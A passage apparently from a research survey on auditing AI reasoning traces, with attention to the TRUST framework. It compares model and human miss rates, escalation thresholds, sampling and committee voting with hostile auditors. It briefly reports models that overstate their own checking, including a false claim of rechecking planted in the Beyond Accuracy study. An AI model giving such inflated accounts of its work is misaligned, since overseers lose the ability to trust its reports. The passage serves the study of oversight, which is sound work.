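| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21% | 27% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 29% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% | 65% |

Kong and colleagues chose the proofs partly because a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts on them, so miss rates on ordinary proofs should be lower. The difference between the models is more informative than the miss rates themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejected a valid proof but passed most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors but rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a mistake. A team worried about missed errors would choose GPT-5.5 and accept the extra work of rechecking the errors it reports.

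Training can help a lot. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and some 1,200 repaired proofs, which served as examples of valid work. They also had the model check each proof eight times and accept it only if it passed every check. On 94 held-out proofs, the model's miss rate fell from 48% to 15%, and its false-alarm rate was 21%. GPT-5.5 had a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 37% on the same proofs. This supports the idea of small, specialised auditors, though 15% is still three times TRUST's figure. The training and test proofs come from the same collection of problems, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

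Cheaper models can also be less consistent at checking proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared four smaller, open models with two frontier models on competition proofs that people had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate but up to about 25% more inconsistent. Every model's accuracy also varied with the wording of its instructions. Naik and colleagues argue that the smaller models have the necessary mathematical ability but that general instructions to act as a judge do not reliably bring it out.

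Sometimes a model lacks knowledge that a specialist would take for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a strict step-by-step checker that rejected every invalid proof in a small, hand-picked set. It also failed to verify three valid proofs, because the model did not know that certain objects in the relevant fields have unwritten default properties. A segment that relies on such conventions is a good candidate for a human expert.

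### The right verdict for the wrong reason

An auditor can reject a flawed segment because of something that is not a flaw. Recchia and colleagues measured this in FindTheFlaws by setting two tasks. A model first had to say whether a solution was correct or flawed. For the flawed solutions, another model then compared its explanation with the error that human experts had identified. The best results on each task were:

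| Material | Judging correct or flawed (F1) | Flaws correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Theorem-based questions | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% |

The two columns use different measures, so the difference between them means little. Comparing models gives clearer evidence. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the error. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it located the first error in 79% of cases, compared with 69% for the best unaided model. Models therefore miss some errors that they can recognise when given a correct solution.

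The hardest task used arguments about computer code that reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning, such as correctly calling a program faulty but blaming the wrong line. The best model identified the flaw only 40% of the time, and the human baseline was 26%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that models find flaws more easily when the final answer is also wrong. This is a problem for auditors, who are most needed when a wrong argument leads to a plausible answer. Some of the difficulty may lie in the task itself, because skilled programmers often disagreed about what the flaw was.

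The models in FindTheFlaws date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also reject flawed work for the wrong reason. In tests by Kong and colleagues, the share of invalid proofs that models caught fell by an average of 12 percentage points when a correct reason was required. TRUST's auditors vote only "pass" or "fail", so an auditor who rejects a flawed segment for the wrong reason gets full credit. If the model that wrote the trace then uses that reason to repair it, the model may change the wrong thing.

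### How an account of the work affects an auditor

Models that write traces often say that they have been thorough, for example that they have verified every requirement. This could make an auditor less careful. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five models and 19 tasks about choosing a restaurant. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The auditing model sees the candidates, excerpts from real reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either meets every requirement or violates exactly one. When there is a violation, the excerpts always include the one that reveals it.

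The researchers kept all this fixed and varied the assistant's account of its work. The assistant gave no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of each requirement, or the same walkthrough plus a claim that it had rechecked one particular requirement. That claim was false when the recommendation was bad.

The auditors rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, but the share of good recommendations they rejected also rose, from 39% without an account to 60% with a detailed one. The increase was largest for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% to 96% when the account included the added claim. The rates for two versions of Claude Opus rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

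Chen and colleagues analyse these results with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well an auditor tells good work from bad and how readily it rejects work. H is the share of flawed work the auditor rejects, and F is the share of sound work it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and larger shares give larger values.

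- **Sensitivity:** d′ = z(H) − z(F). A higher value means that the auditor distinguishes flawed from sound work better.
- **Criterion:** c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. A lower value means that the auditor needs less doubt to reject something.

Between no account and the most elaborate one, sensitivity changed little, from 2.4 to 2.7, while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The auditors had become more suspicious. Someone looking only at overall accuracy, which fell from 80% to 70%, might conclude that they had become less able and needed replacing, when they needed a different threshold.

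In half of the trials, the review excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, which caused some of the false alarms. About 60% of the false alarms in those trials included an objection to the missing names. Labelling each excerpt with its restaurant eliminated this objection and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the account became more detailed, often because the reviews left one of the requirements unconfirmed.

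Segments of a trace can easily lack a subject, as the unlabelled reviews did. An auditor can't judge "This is within the normal range" without knowing which measurement it refers to, so whoever cuts the trace should add the missing subject. It may also help to remove a model's assurances about its own checking before an auditor sees the segment, as Chen and colleagues suggest for susceptible auditors. The near-perfect detection rate does not show that errors in harder material would be caught as often, because these errors were simple, the evidence against them was always visible, and the accounts were short templates rather than the long working of a real reasoning model.

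### Routing by level, difficulty and stakes

TRUST assigns each segment to a tier before anyone has checked it. Huang and colleagues write the rule as a function of the segment's level in the dependency graph, its difficulty, its subject and the harm an error could do, but they do not fully define the function. Single operations go to programs, hard steps go to people, and an ambiguous segment moves up a tier if it concerns medicine, law or money. People also settle appeals and disagreements among lower tiers.

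This kind of routing is predictable and uses few resources, but it depends on labels that a model assigns based on how the text looks. The flawed age segment in the stroke trace ends with a comparison between 1.4 and 75. A model could reasonably label that comparison as a single operation, and it would then go only to a program and pass. The rule for high stakes would not help, because it applies to ambiguous segments and the comparison doesn't look ambiguous.

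### Escalation on low confidence

Another approach is to have a cheap auditor check every segment and call a better one only when the first one's confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version with a mathematical guarantee. Its judges choose the better of two texts, but the method would also work for passing or rejecting a segment.

Each judge gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches a threshold λ, the verdict stands. Otherwise the item goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the system abstains. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and an acceptable risk that the guarantee fails, δ. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

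P(the judge agrees with people, given that its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α.

To find λ, Jung and colleagues use a calibration set of several hundred items that people have judged. They begin with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it. From that count they calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds α.

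Suppose that α and δ are both 10% and that 200 calibration items lie above some threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the observed disagreement rate is 6% and its upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, still below 10%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails. In tests on summaries with a 90% agreement target, the full method met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs, while GPT-4 with a threshold chosen from the observed rate alone met it in 48%.

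The guarantee has several limits that matter for an audit:

- It covers only the items that the system judges. In the test on summaries, the system abstained on 44% of them. If people had to take over at that rate, they would receive far more than the 5% to 10% of segments that TRUST gives them.
- The calibration items must resemble the items under audit. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when the two sets contained answers from different chatbots, but a move from school mathematics to medicine would be a much bigger change.
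- The target is agreement with the majority of human judges. Where people tend to miss a flaw, a judge can meet the target by missing it too.
- Agreement is an average over all items, so it says little about rare flaws.

The last limit is especially serious for reasoning traces. If 2% of segments are flawed, a judge that passes everything would meet a 95% target while missing every flaw. To limit the miss rate, the audit would have to calibrate on flawed segments alone. Even if the judge catches every known flaw it is tested on, the audit needs at least 22 of them to show with 90% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 10% of flaws.

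### When the cheaper auditor is confidently wrong

Escalation helps only with errors in segments that the first auditor marks as uncertain. Suppose a model working alone would miss 20 of 100 flawed segments. If it marks 15 of those 20 as uncertain and sends them to reviewers who miss 30% of flaws, about ten of the 20 will still get through. If it marks only two, about 19 will get through. More accurate reviewers would hardly change that, because even a perfect expert would see only two of the 20 segments.

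Models often judge their own reliability poorly. Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to state its confidence and tested how well the answers separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the stated confidence scored 0.55. Their own method shows the model examples of several people's judgements, asks it to imitate each person in turn, and treats disagreement among the imitations as doubt. It scored 0.72, which is clearly better but still far from a reliable warning that a verdict is wrong.

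In an extreme case reported by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so no threshold could separate the two. Gemma 3 27B was more useful as a first auditor because its confidence averaged 76 for wrong rejections and 91 for correct acceptances. These results concern false alarms, because the models missed almost nothing in that experiment. The figures don't show whether models are equally confident when they miss a subtle flaw, which matters more for escalation.

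Calibration on human judgements can reveal that a judge's confidence is uninformative, but it can't make that judge useful, because the system then has to abstain on nearly everything. In one comparison by Jung and colleagues, which used a simpler way of setting the threshold, the small model Mistral-7B could not decide any item on its own at an 85% target.

### Random sampling

People can also check segments chosen at random. An error in a segment that looks easy, or that the models are confident about, is then as likely to be selected as any other segment, though the chance of selecting any one flaw is small.

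Suppose a trace of 200 segments has one flaw that the answer depends on. People check 20 segments at random and miss 30% of the flaws in the segments they check. The flawed segment has a 10% chance of being in the sample and a 70% chance of being caught if it is, so the probability of detection is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. Raising it to 50% would take 143 checks, and checking all 200 segments would raise it only to 70%.

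A clean sample is also weak evidence that a trace is mostly sound. Suppose the same people check 20 of the 200 segments and find nothing wrong. At the usual 95% confidence level, nearly a fifth of the segments could still be flawed.

Sampling works much better for estimating how often a model makes mistakes. Suppose people check 20 random segments from each of 1,000 such traces, or 20,000 in all, and each trace again has one flaw. The sample will contain about 100 flaws, and people will catch about 70. Dividing 70 by 20,000 gives 0.35%, and dividing that by 0.7 to allow for the misses gives the true rate of 0.5%. Random variation would usually leave the estimate between 0.4% and 0.6%. The same number of checks would give almost the same margin if the developer had a million traces.

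The calculation assumes that people never raise false alarms. If they wrongly rejected even 1% of the sound segments, they would produce about 199 false alarms alongside the 70 real catches, and the uncorrected estimate would be far too high. When both of the auditors' error rates are known, the correction is

flaw rate = (rejection rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

In this example the rejection rate would be 269 in 20,000, or 1.345%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.69 gives 0.5% again. But when flaws are this rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate makes the estimate badly wrong. If the auditors' false-alarm rate were 1% but the developer believed it was 0.5%, the formula would give 1.2%, more than twice the true flaw rate. A second, more careful check of the 269 rejected segments would be a safer way to remove the false alarms, and it would add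 little work to the first 20,000 checks.

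## How well people check reasoning

In TRUST, Huang and colleagues assume that a human auditor gets 30% of verdicts wrong. Researchers who build test sets pay experts to label reasoning, and they report how long the work takes and how often the experts agree, which gives some evidence of how accurate human auditors are. Other researchers have run experiments in which people read traces, sometimes with planted errors.

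### What an expert's verdict costs

Hard2Verify describes the annotation work in the most detail. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, to judge its 1,860 steps. Each of the 200 solutions was graded by one annotator, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. The annotators had official solutions to compare with and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models.

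In Hard2Verify, grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63. The longest solution took up to four hours. The total was about 510 hours, or 16 minutes per step, including ten minutes for the first grading. The strict rule that any step derived from an error is also wrong probably shortened the work, since annotators can mark such steps wrong without examining them closely.

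TRUST prices a human check at $1 to $10. If a check takes ten minutes, an expert earns about $6 to $60 an hour, and only the top of that range would attract a mathematician. If people check seven of a trace's 100 segments, and those segments are as hard as olympiad steps, one expert needs about 70 minutes and a committee of three needs three and a half hours of labour in total. Auditors who receive isolated segments may need longer because they have to learn the context of each one, whereas Hard2Verify's annotators could spread the work of learning the context over about nine steps of the same solution.

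### Labels that experts agree on

For OPV, Wu and colleagues discarded disputed solutions. Three experts separately looked for the first wrong step in each solution, using a reference solution. A label counted only if all three accepted the solution, or if at least two placed the first error within the same two-step window. The window allowed for errors that spread over more than one step. A solution got no label if, for example, two experts accepted it and the third rejected it, or if the three placed the first error at steps 1, 5 and 9.

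In the OPV test set, all three experts agreed on 77% of the flawed solutions to school problems, 85% of those to competition problems and 100% of those to undergraduate problems. These figures overstate how often experts agree, because the test set excludes the most disputed solutions. The 100% agreement on 600 flawed undergraduate solutions suggests that Wu and colleagues kept only unanimous cases at that level. An audit would have to judge the disputed solutions too.

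Raw agreement can also mislead because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items two people agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

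Suppose two auditors each reject 10 of 100 segments, and six of their rejections coincide. They agree on 92 segments, rejecting six and passing 86. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. Most of their agreement is on segments they both pass. Of the 14 segments that at least one auditor rejects, they both reject only six. If each auditor had rejected half of the segments, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

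*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between two annotators who worked separately on a large set of small judgements. The paper studies deep research agents, which plan a search, read what they find and write a report. A language model split the record of each agent's work into small units, such as one claim or one planned action. The annotators, who had backgrounds in language processing and fact-checking, labelled 20 of these records, which contained about 8,800 units. Many units required a narrow judgement, such as whether a retrieved page supports a claim. The annotators later resolved all their differences through discussion, but the kappa measures their agreement before that.

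### Searching a long history for one cause

People agree much less when they have to find the one step that ruined a long piece of work. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed attempts by AI agents at tasks such as repairing software, planning trips and using websites, with an average of 156 recorded steps per attempt. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that no later step repaired. They knew that each attempt had failed, and they had factual summaries written by a model to help them navigate the steps.

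The researchers compared 310 pairs of annotations in which two students had studied the same attempt. The students named the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps no more than five apart in 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Most of the disagreements were therefore probably about which event mattered, since students who disagreed only about where an event began would usually have chosen steps close together. The students agreed on which agent or role was responsible in 66.1% of pairs.

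One of the travel-planning attempts shows why errors are hard to locate. At step 73, an agent begins to record nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. In later checks, it corrects a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but leaves the hotel total unchanged. A reader has to notice the wrong unit, follow the price through the later planning, and see that the correction didn't fix it. Someone who works backwards from the wrong total might mark the check that missed the problem as the error, but under the annotation rules the error is the step that introduced it.

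Two people choosing among so many steps would rarely pick the same one by chance, so 40.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4. Several differences between the tasks probably help explain why this is lower than the 0.83 for small factual units. A factual unit has only a few possible labels, and the evidence for it is often in one or two places. A root cause can be any of 150 steps, with evidence scattered through the history, and people must judge which step caused another, which is easy to get wrong. Disagreeing about one early event can also change the whole answer, while disagreeing about one of 8,800 units hardly affects the total. But the annotators, material and instructions differed as well, so the type of question may not explain the whole gap.

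This is another reason to ask human auditors only about single segments and let a program carry failures forward. Giving the whole search to a model would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle disagreements between students. Their best automated method found the resulting root step in only 24% of attempts. With a stronger model, Kimi K3, the method reached 31.5% on a smaller sample.

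### What helps people read a trace

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to read a flawed trace, find the errors and explain them. Several said that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four could not connect conclusions with their premises, because the model kept branching, correcting itself and returning to earlier points. Some participants began looking for errors in the model's plan, some in its main assumptions and results, and some in passages where it repeated itself. Nine people are too few to show how common these problems are, but their experience suggests why a person might read an entire trace and still miss a flaw.

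Better presentation can make a trace easier to follow. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested this with 18 people from technical and non-technical fields. Each read three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one on a reading question, one on a school arithmetic problem and one on a logic puzzle. They saw one trace as plain text, one as nested blocks and one as a timeline. For the two visual layouts, another model had grouped the text into phases and summarised each one, and participants could click through to the original wording.

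| Result | Plain text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Perceived workload (median, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Correctly found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
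| Correctly judged the final answer | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The layouts helped people understand what the model had done, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of them to plain text. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the visual layouts displayed the share of checking directly. Participants were no better at judging whether the answer was right and did not finish significantly faster. The problems were easy enough that nearly everyone judged the answers correctly from plain text, which left little room for the experiment to show better judgment. It also did not test whether people could find a wrong step in reasoning that reached a right answer.

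Participants gave the logic of the traces a median rating of 5 out of 5 when they saw nested blocks and 4 when they saw plain text, although the reasoning was the same in every layout. Felder and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to better understanding, but a tidy layout may also make reasoning look sounder than it is. If the summary of a phase leaves out a bad inference, auditors who rely on summaries may never open the text that contains it.

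### Flags that point to possible errors

Software can also mark suspicious steps for a person to check. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built a tool, ReasonDiag, that splits a trace into sentences and works out which sentences depend on which. It searches the web for evidence on factual claims and translates inferences into formal logic so a program can test them. A reader can click a flagged sentence to see the evidence or premises behind the flag.

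The researchers tested the flags on 13 traces that ten annotators had labelled sentence by sentence. On average, the tool flagged 80% of the flawed sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. Suppose a trace has 100 checkable sentences, ten of them flawed. At these rates, the tool would flag about 26, eight of them flawed and 18 sound. Someone who read only the flagged sentences would skip about three quarters of the checkable sentences but could find at most eight of the ten flaws. If they missed 30% of the flaws they read, they would find between five and six. They might also begin to dismiss flags too quickly after many false alarms.

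Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag to examine two flawed traces. One participant, a mathematics student who knew little about AI, examined a 97-step calculation. She selected the final answer, followed the highlighted chain of premises backwards, and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate wrong steps. They found it less useful where dense links crossed on the screen, and one said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

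No comparison group read the same traces as plain text, so these ratings do not show that people found more errors with the tool. The mathematics student's search does show how flags and a dependency graph can work together. She did not have to read all 97 steps in order, but her route depended on the tool finding both the error and the links between steps.

### Misses and false alarms

An experiment has to include both sound and flawed reasoning to measure people's misses and false alarms separately. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 800 paid online workers on both kinds. Each worker saw a picture, a description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The worker then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

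Some workers saw reasoning that a model and two human annotators had checked for errors. The others saw a version in which the researchers had planted one error by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or description.

| Reasoning shown | Workers who reported an error | Rate of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 15.5% false alarms |
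| Missing step | 39.4% | 60.6% misses |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 31.0% misses |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 33.7% misses |

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they have to work out what should have been there to notice a missing step. Some workers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, so some of these misses may not be failures of attention. Excluding people who answered very quickly did not change the detection rates much, so skimming is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

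Park and colleagues gave six models the same task and found a similar weakness. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. This limits what escalation can achieve. If a model passes a segment because it missed a gap, a person who receives the segment may well miss it too.

More specific instructions helped the models detect missing steps. Given a general instruction to look for errors, they detected 31% of missing steps. Given a list of error types, they detected 79%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. An instruction aimed at missing steps raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Park and colleagues did not test these instructions on people, but it would be easy to ask human auditors directly whether a necessary premise is missing.

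### Tone and deference

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and "clearly" and "definitely" to others. Workers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged versions and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures appear to include reasoning without errors, because they are well below the 58% average detection rate for planted errors. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections, though Park and colleagues found the largest effect on missing steps.

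An audit could remove confident wording before auditors see a segment, but then they would not be judging the model's exact text. A note telling auditors to ignore such wording would preserve the text but might not work as well.

People may also check reasoning less critically when they like its conclusion. Workers who agreed more with the model's moral verdict were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). However, workers gave their view of the verdict after looking for errors, so finding an error may instead have made them agree less. Workers who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict about as much as workers who had read sound reasoning.

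In a layered audit, people may also defer to a lower tier's verdict if they see it before giving their own. Park and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would give two groups of people the same segments and show only one group a model's verdicts, some of them wrong.

Some existing procedures already reduce the risk. *LongRCA Bench* used model summaries that described what happened without identifying which step was to blame. TRUST hides each auditor's vote until the others have committed to theirs, and a model's verdict on an escalated segment could be hidden in the same way. Reviewers could still infer from the escalation that something may be wrong, but mixing in randomly chosen segments would make that inference less reliable. Hard2Verify's annotators, by contrast, could consult language models while they worked, so some of its human labels may reflect a model's output.

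### Expertise and fatigue

The annotation projects recruited people with relevant training, as did TRUST's own trial, which used doctoral students. But training alone does not make verdicts reliable. Programmers disagreed over flaws in FindTheFlaws, and the computer science students who worked on *LongRCA Bench* often disagreed about failures in software and other computer tasks.

Comparing these results with the online workers' does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the tasks were so different. Besides their training, the mathematicians had an official solution to consult, could spend an hour or more on each case and could correct one another. Auditors in ordinary use have no official solution, and a TRUST auditor sees only fragments of the trace. Error rates from an expert labelling project will therefore tend to underestimate those in an audit, even if the same experts do both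 jobs.

There is less evidence on fatigue. In Park and colleagues' study, each worker judged one piece of reasoning, so nobody could tire over a series. ReTrace's participants read three traces in sessions of about an hour, and the order varied between people to cancel out effects such as fatigue. At Hard2Verify's pace, an auditor would check about 40 to 50 steps in a working day, and their accuracy could be quite different between the first ten and the last ten.

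An audit can measure how well its auditors check reasoning by giving them test segments, which look like ordinary work but have a known verdict. Including the same number at the start and end of each shift would show whether auditors make more mistakes later in the shift. The test segments need to include both sound and flawed reasoning, because a tired auditor might start to pass everything or to reject anything that is hard to follow.

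### Whether 30% is a reasonable assumption

The online workers had an average miss rate of 42%, with the three kinds of error weighted equally, and a false-alarm rate of about 15%. A single error rate of 30% does not fit these results, because the overall rate depends on how many segments are flawed. It would be 30% only if slightly more than half were flawed, and about 18% if one in ten were, although the workers would still miss 42% of the flaws.

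The expert data give rough lower limits on error, though they separate misses from false alarms less cleanly. In OPV's flawed school problems, one of the three experts disagreed with the accepted label in 23% of cases. That is about 8% of individual verdicts, and the true rate is probably higher because the most disputed cases are missing. For the research agents, if the annotators had used two labels equally often, a kappa of 0.83 would mean they agreed on 91.5% of units. Two people who each made independent errors on 4.5% of units would agree that often. The real error rate could be higher, since two people who miss the same flaw count as agreeing.

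The same reasoning gives a much higher minimum error rate for root causes. If each attempt in *LongRCA Bench* has one correct root step and the students worked independently, they were right at most about 63% of the time on average, because 63% of 63% is about 40%. Their error rate was therefore at least about 37%.

The assumed 30% lies between these extremes. It may be reasonable for the hard segments that TRUST sends to people, but studies of easier factual units or of whole-trace searches cannot establish it. A single rate is especially misleading when flaws are rare. In the earlier example of 20,000 randomly chosen segments with 100 flaws, reviewers with the online workers' rates would catch 58 flaws and raise about 3,080 false alarms.

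## Combining several auditors' votes on one segment

The online workers tested by Park and colleagues missed about 42% of the planted errors. An audit can try to catch more of them by having several auditors vote on the same segment. This helps only if each auditor is good enough individually and they do not all make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. If each auditor judges a segment correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote among three auditors is right 78% of the time. With five auditors this rises to 84%, and with 21 it rises to 97%. The probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

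The theorem has two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) examines in detail. Voters must be competent, meaning each is right more than half the time. Their verdicts must also be independent, so that learning whether one voter is right gives no information about whether the others are.

If auditors are not competent in this sense, adding more of them makes the verdict worse. The workers in Park and colleagues' study overlooked a missing step 61% of the time. If five people with that miss rate voted independently, a majority would pass about 70% of segments with a missing step.

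Independence can fail even if the auditors never communicate. They may read the same misleading sentence or have learned from the same textbook, so their errors coincide. Among segments that mislead auditors in the same way, the verdicts might well be independent. But most auditors are wrong on the most misleading segments, so the competence condition fails there. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between the two conditions. A committee of auditors can therefore do well overall and still miss one kind of flaw almost every time.

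### The chance of reaching a quorum

TRUST requires more than a simple majority. A committee has k seats, and the quorum q is 0.66k, rounded up. Each seat is hostile with probability ρ, in which case its holder always votes wrongly. An honest auditor votes wrongly with probability ε. Huang and colleagues give the probability that at least q votes are correct as

p = Σₘ C(k, m) ρᵐ (1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻ᵐ × Σ꜀ C(k − m, c) (1 − ε)ᶜ εᵏ⁻ᵐ⁻ᶜ

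Here m is the number of hostile seats, from 0 to k, and c is the number of correct votes from the honest seats, from q to k − m. C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m seats out of k. The double sum simplifies because each seat votes correctly with probability s = (1 − ρ)(1 − ε), so p is the probability that at least q of the k seats do so.

The 2026 paper gives an example with five people, a 30% honest error rate and a 10% chance that each seat is hostile, where at least four votes must be correct. Each seat is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The probability of exactly four correct votes is 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37, or 0.291, and the probability of five is 0.63⁵, or 0.099. The probability of at least four is therefore 0.391, but the paper gives 0.847. Removing the hostile seats would raise the result only to 0.528, and also replacing the four-vote quorum with a simple majority would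 raise it to 0.837.

The formula applies only to sound segments, because it counts correct votes, while TRUST's voting rule counts votes to pass. The two counts are the same only if the segment deserves to pass. A flawed segment passes if at least four of the five people vote wrongly, which has a probability of about 7%. The committee in the example is therefore very strict. If 80% of the segments it received were sound, 96% of those it passed would be sound, but 72% of those it rejected would also be sound.

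The size of the committee matters in an odd way, as the same calculation shows for other sizes:

| People on the committee | Votes needed | Sound segments that pass | Flawed segments that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 3 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 4 | 39% | 7% |
| 7 | 5 | 49% | 7% |
| 9 | 6 | 56% | 7% |
| 101 | 67 | 28% | almost none |
| 1,001 | 661 | 2.5% | almost none |

Rounding the quorum to a whole number of votes causes the jumps among small committees. A committee of five needs four votes (80%), while a committee of nine needs six (67%), so nine people pass more sound segments than five without passing more flawed ones. In very large committees, the share of correct votes settles near 63%, which is below the quorum, so they almost never pass anything. Huang and colleagues write that accuracy improves exponentially with committee size, but their proof assumes a simple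 majority and no hostile seats.

The result also depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose five people vote independently, each with the error rates of Park and colleagues' workers, and a segment needs four votes to pass. They would pass 83% of sound segments, 3% of those with contradictions and 35% of those with missing steps.

### How many hostile seats a committee can tolerate

Huang and colleagues claim that TRUST guarantees correct results with 30% hostile participants. If hostile auditors always vote wrongly and honest ones err 30% of the time, each vote is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A committee of five that needs four votes to pass a segment would then pass 18% of sound segments and 20% of flawed ones, so a pass would be slight evidence that the segment was flawed.

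The claim draws on research into Byzantine fault tolerance, which studies how networks of computers can agree even when some fail or cheat. In these networks, a two-thirds quorum can withstand nearly a third of the machines being hostile because every honest machine gets the right answer. Human auditors with a 30% error rate use up most of that margin through ordinary mistakes.

For a large committee to pass sound segments reliably, (1 − ρ) × 0.7 must exceed 0.66, which allows at most about 6% hostile seats. A simple-majority rule would allow just under 29%. The claimed 30% would hold for a large committee whose honest members erred only 5% of the time, but TRUST assumes that error rate for models, not people.

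### Weighting votes by reliability

The formula gives every seat one vote, but TRUST weights votes by stake, the deposit each auditor has put down. An auditor who holds more than 34% of a committee's stake can block any segment alone. A larger deposit also raises an auditor's chance of selection and may make the auditor more careful, but it is not evidence of skill.

Weighting votes by reliability makes more sense than counting them equally. If one auditor is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best auditor alone. For independent auditors with accuracy p, the ideal weight is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). This gives the best auditor a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the best auditor's vote always decides the result.

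An auditor's approvals and rejections may deserve different weights. If an auditor has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, a vote to pass multiplies the odds that the segment is sound by (1 − f)/m, and a vote to reject multiplies the odds that it is flawed by (1 − m)/f. On Hard2Verify, an approval from Llama 3.3 70B multiplies the odds of soundness by only 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, while a rejection multiplies the odds of a flaw by about five. A good weighting would therefore count this model's rejections heavily and give its approvals almost no weight.

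Setting these weights requires knowing each auditor's error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing any of the true answers. They had patient records in mind, where several observers may record the same detail differently.

Their method alternates between two calculations, which the data-labelling company Toloka describes in its software documentation. The first uses the current error rates to estimate the probability of each possible true answer. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The two calculations repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose auditors A and B agree on 95 of 100 segments, while C agrees with them only half the time. Starting from the majority verdicts, the method estimates C's error rate at near 50% and gives C's votes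 almost no weight in the next round.

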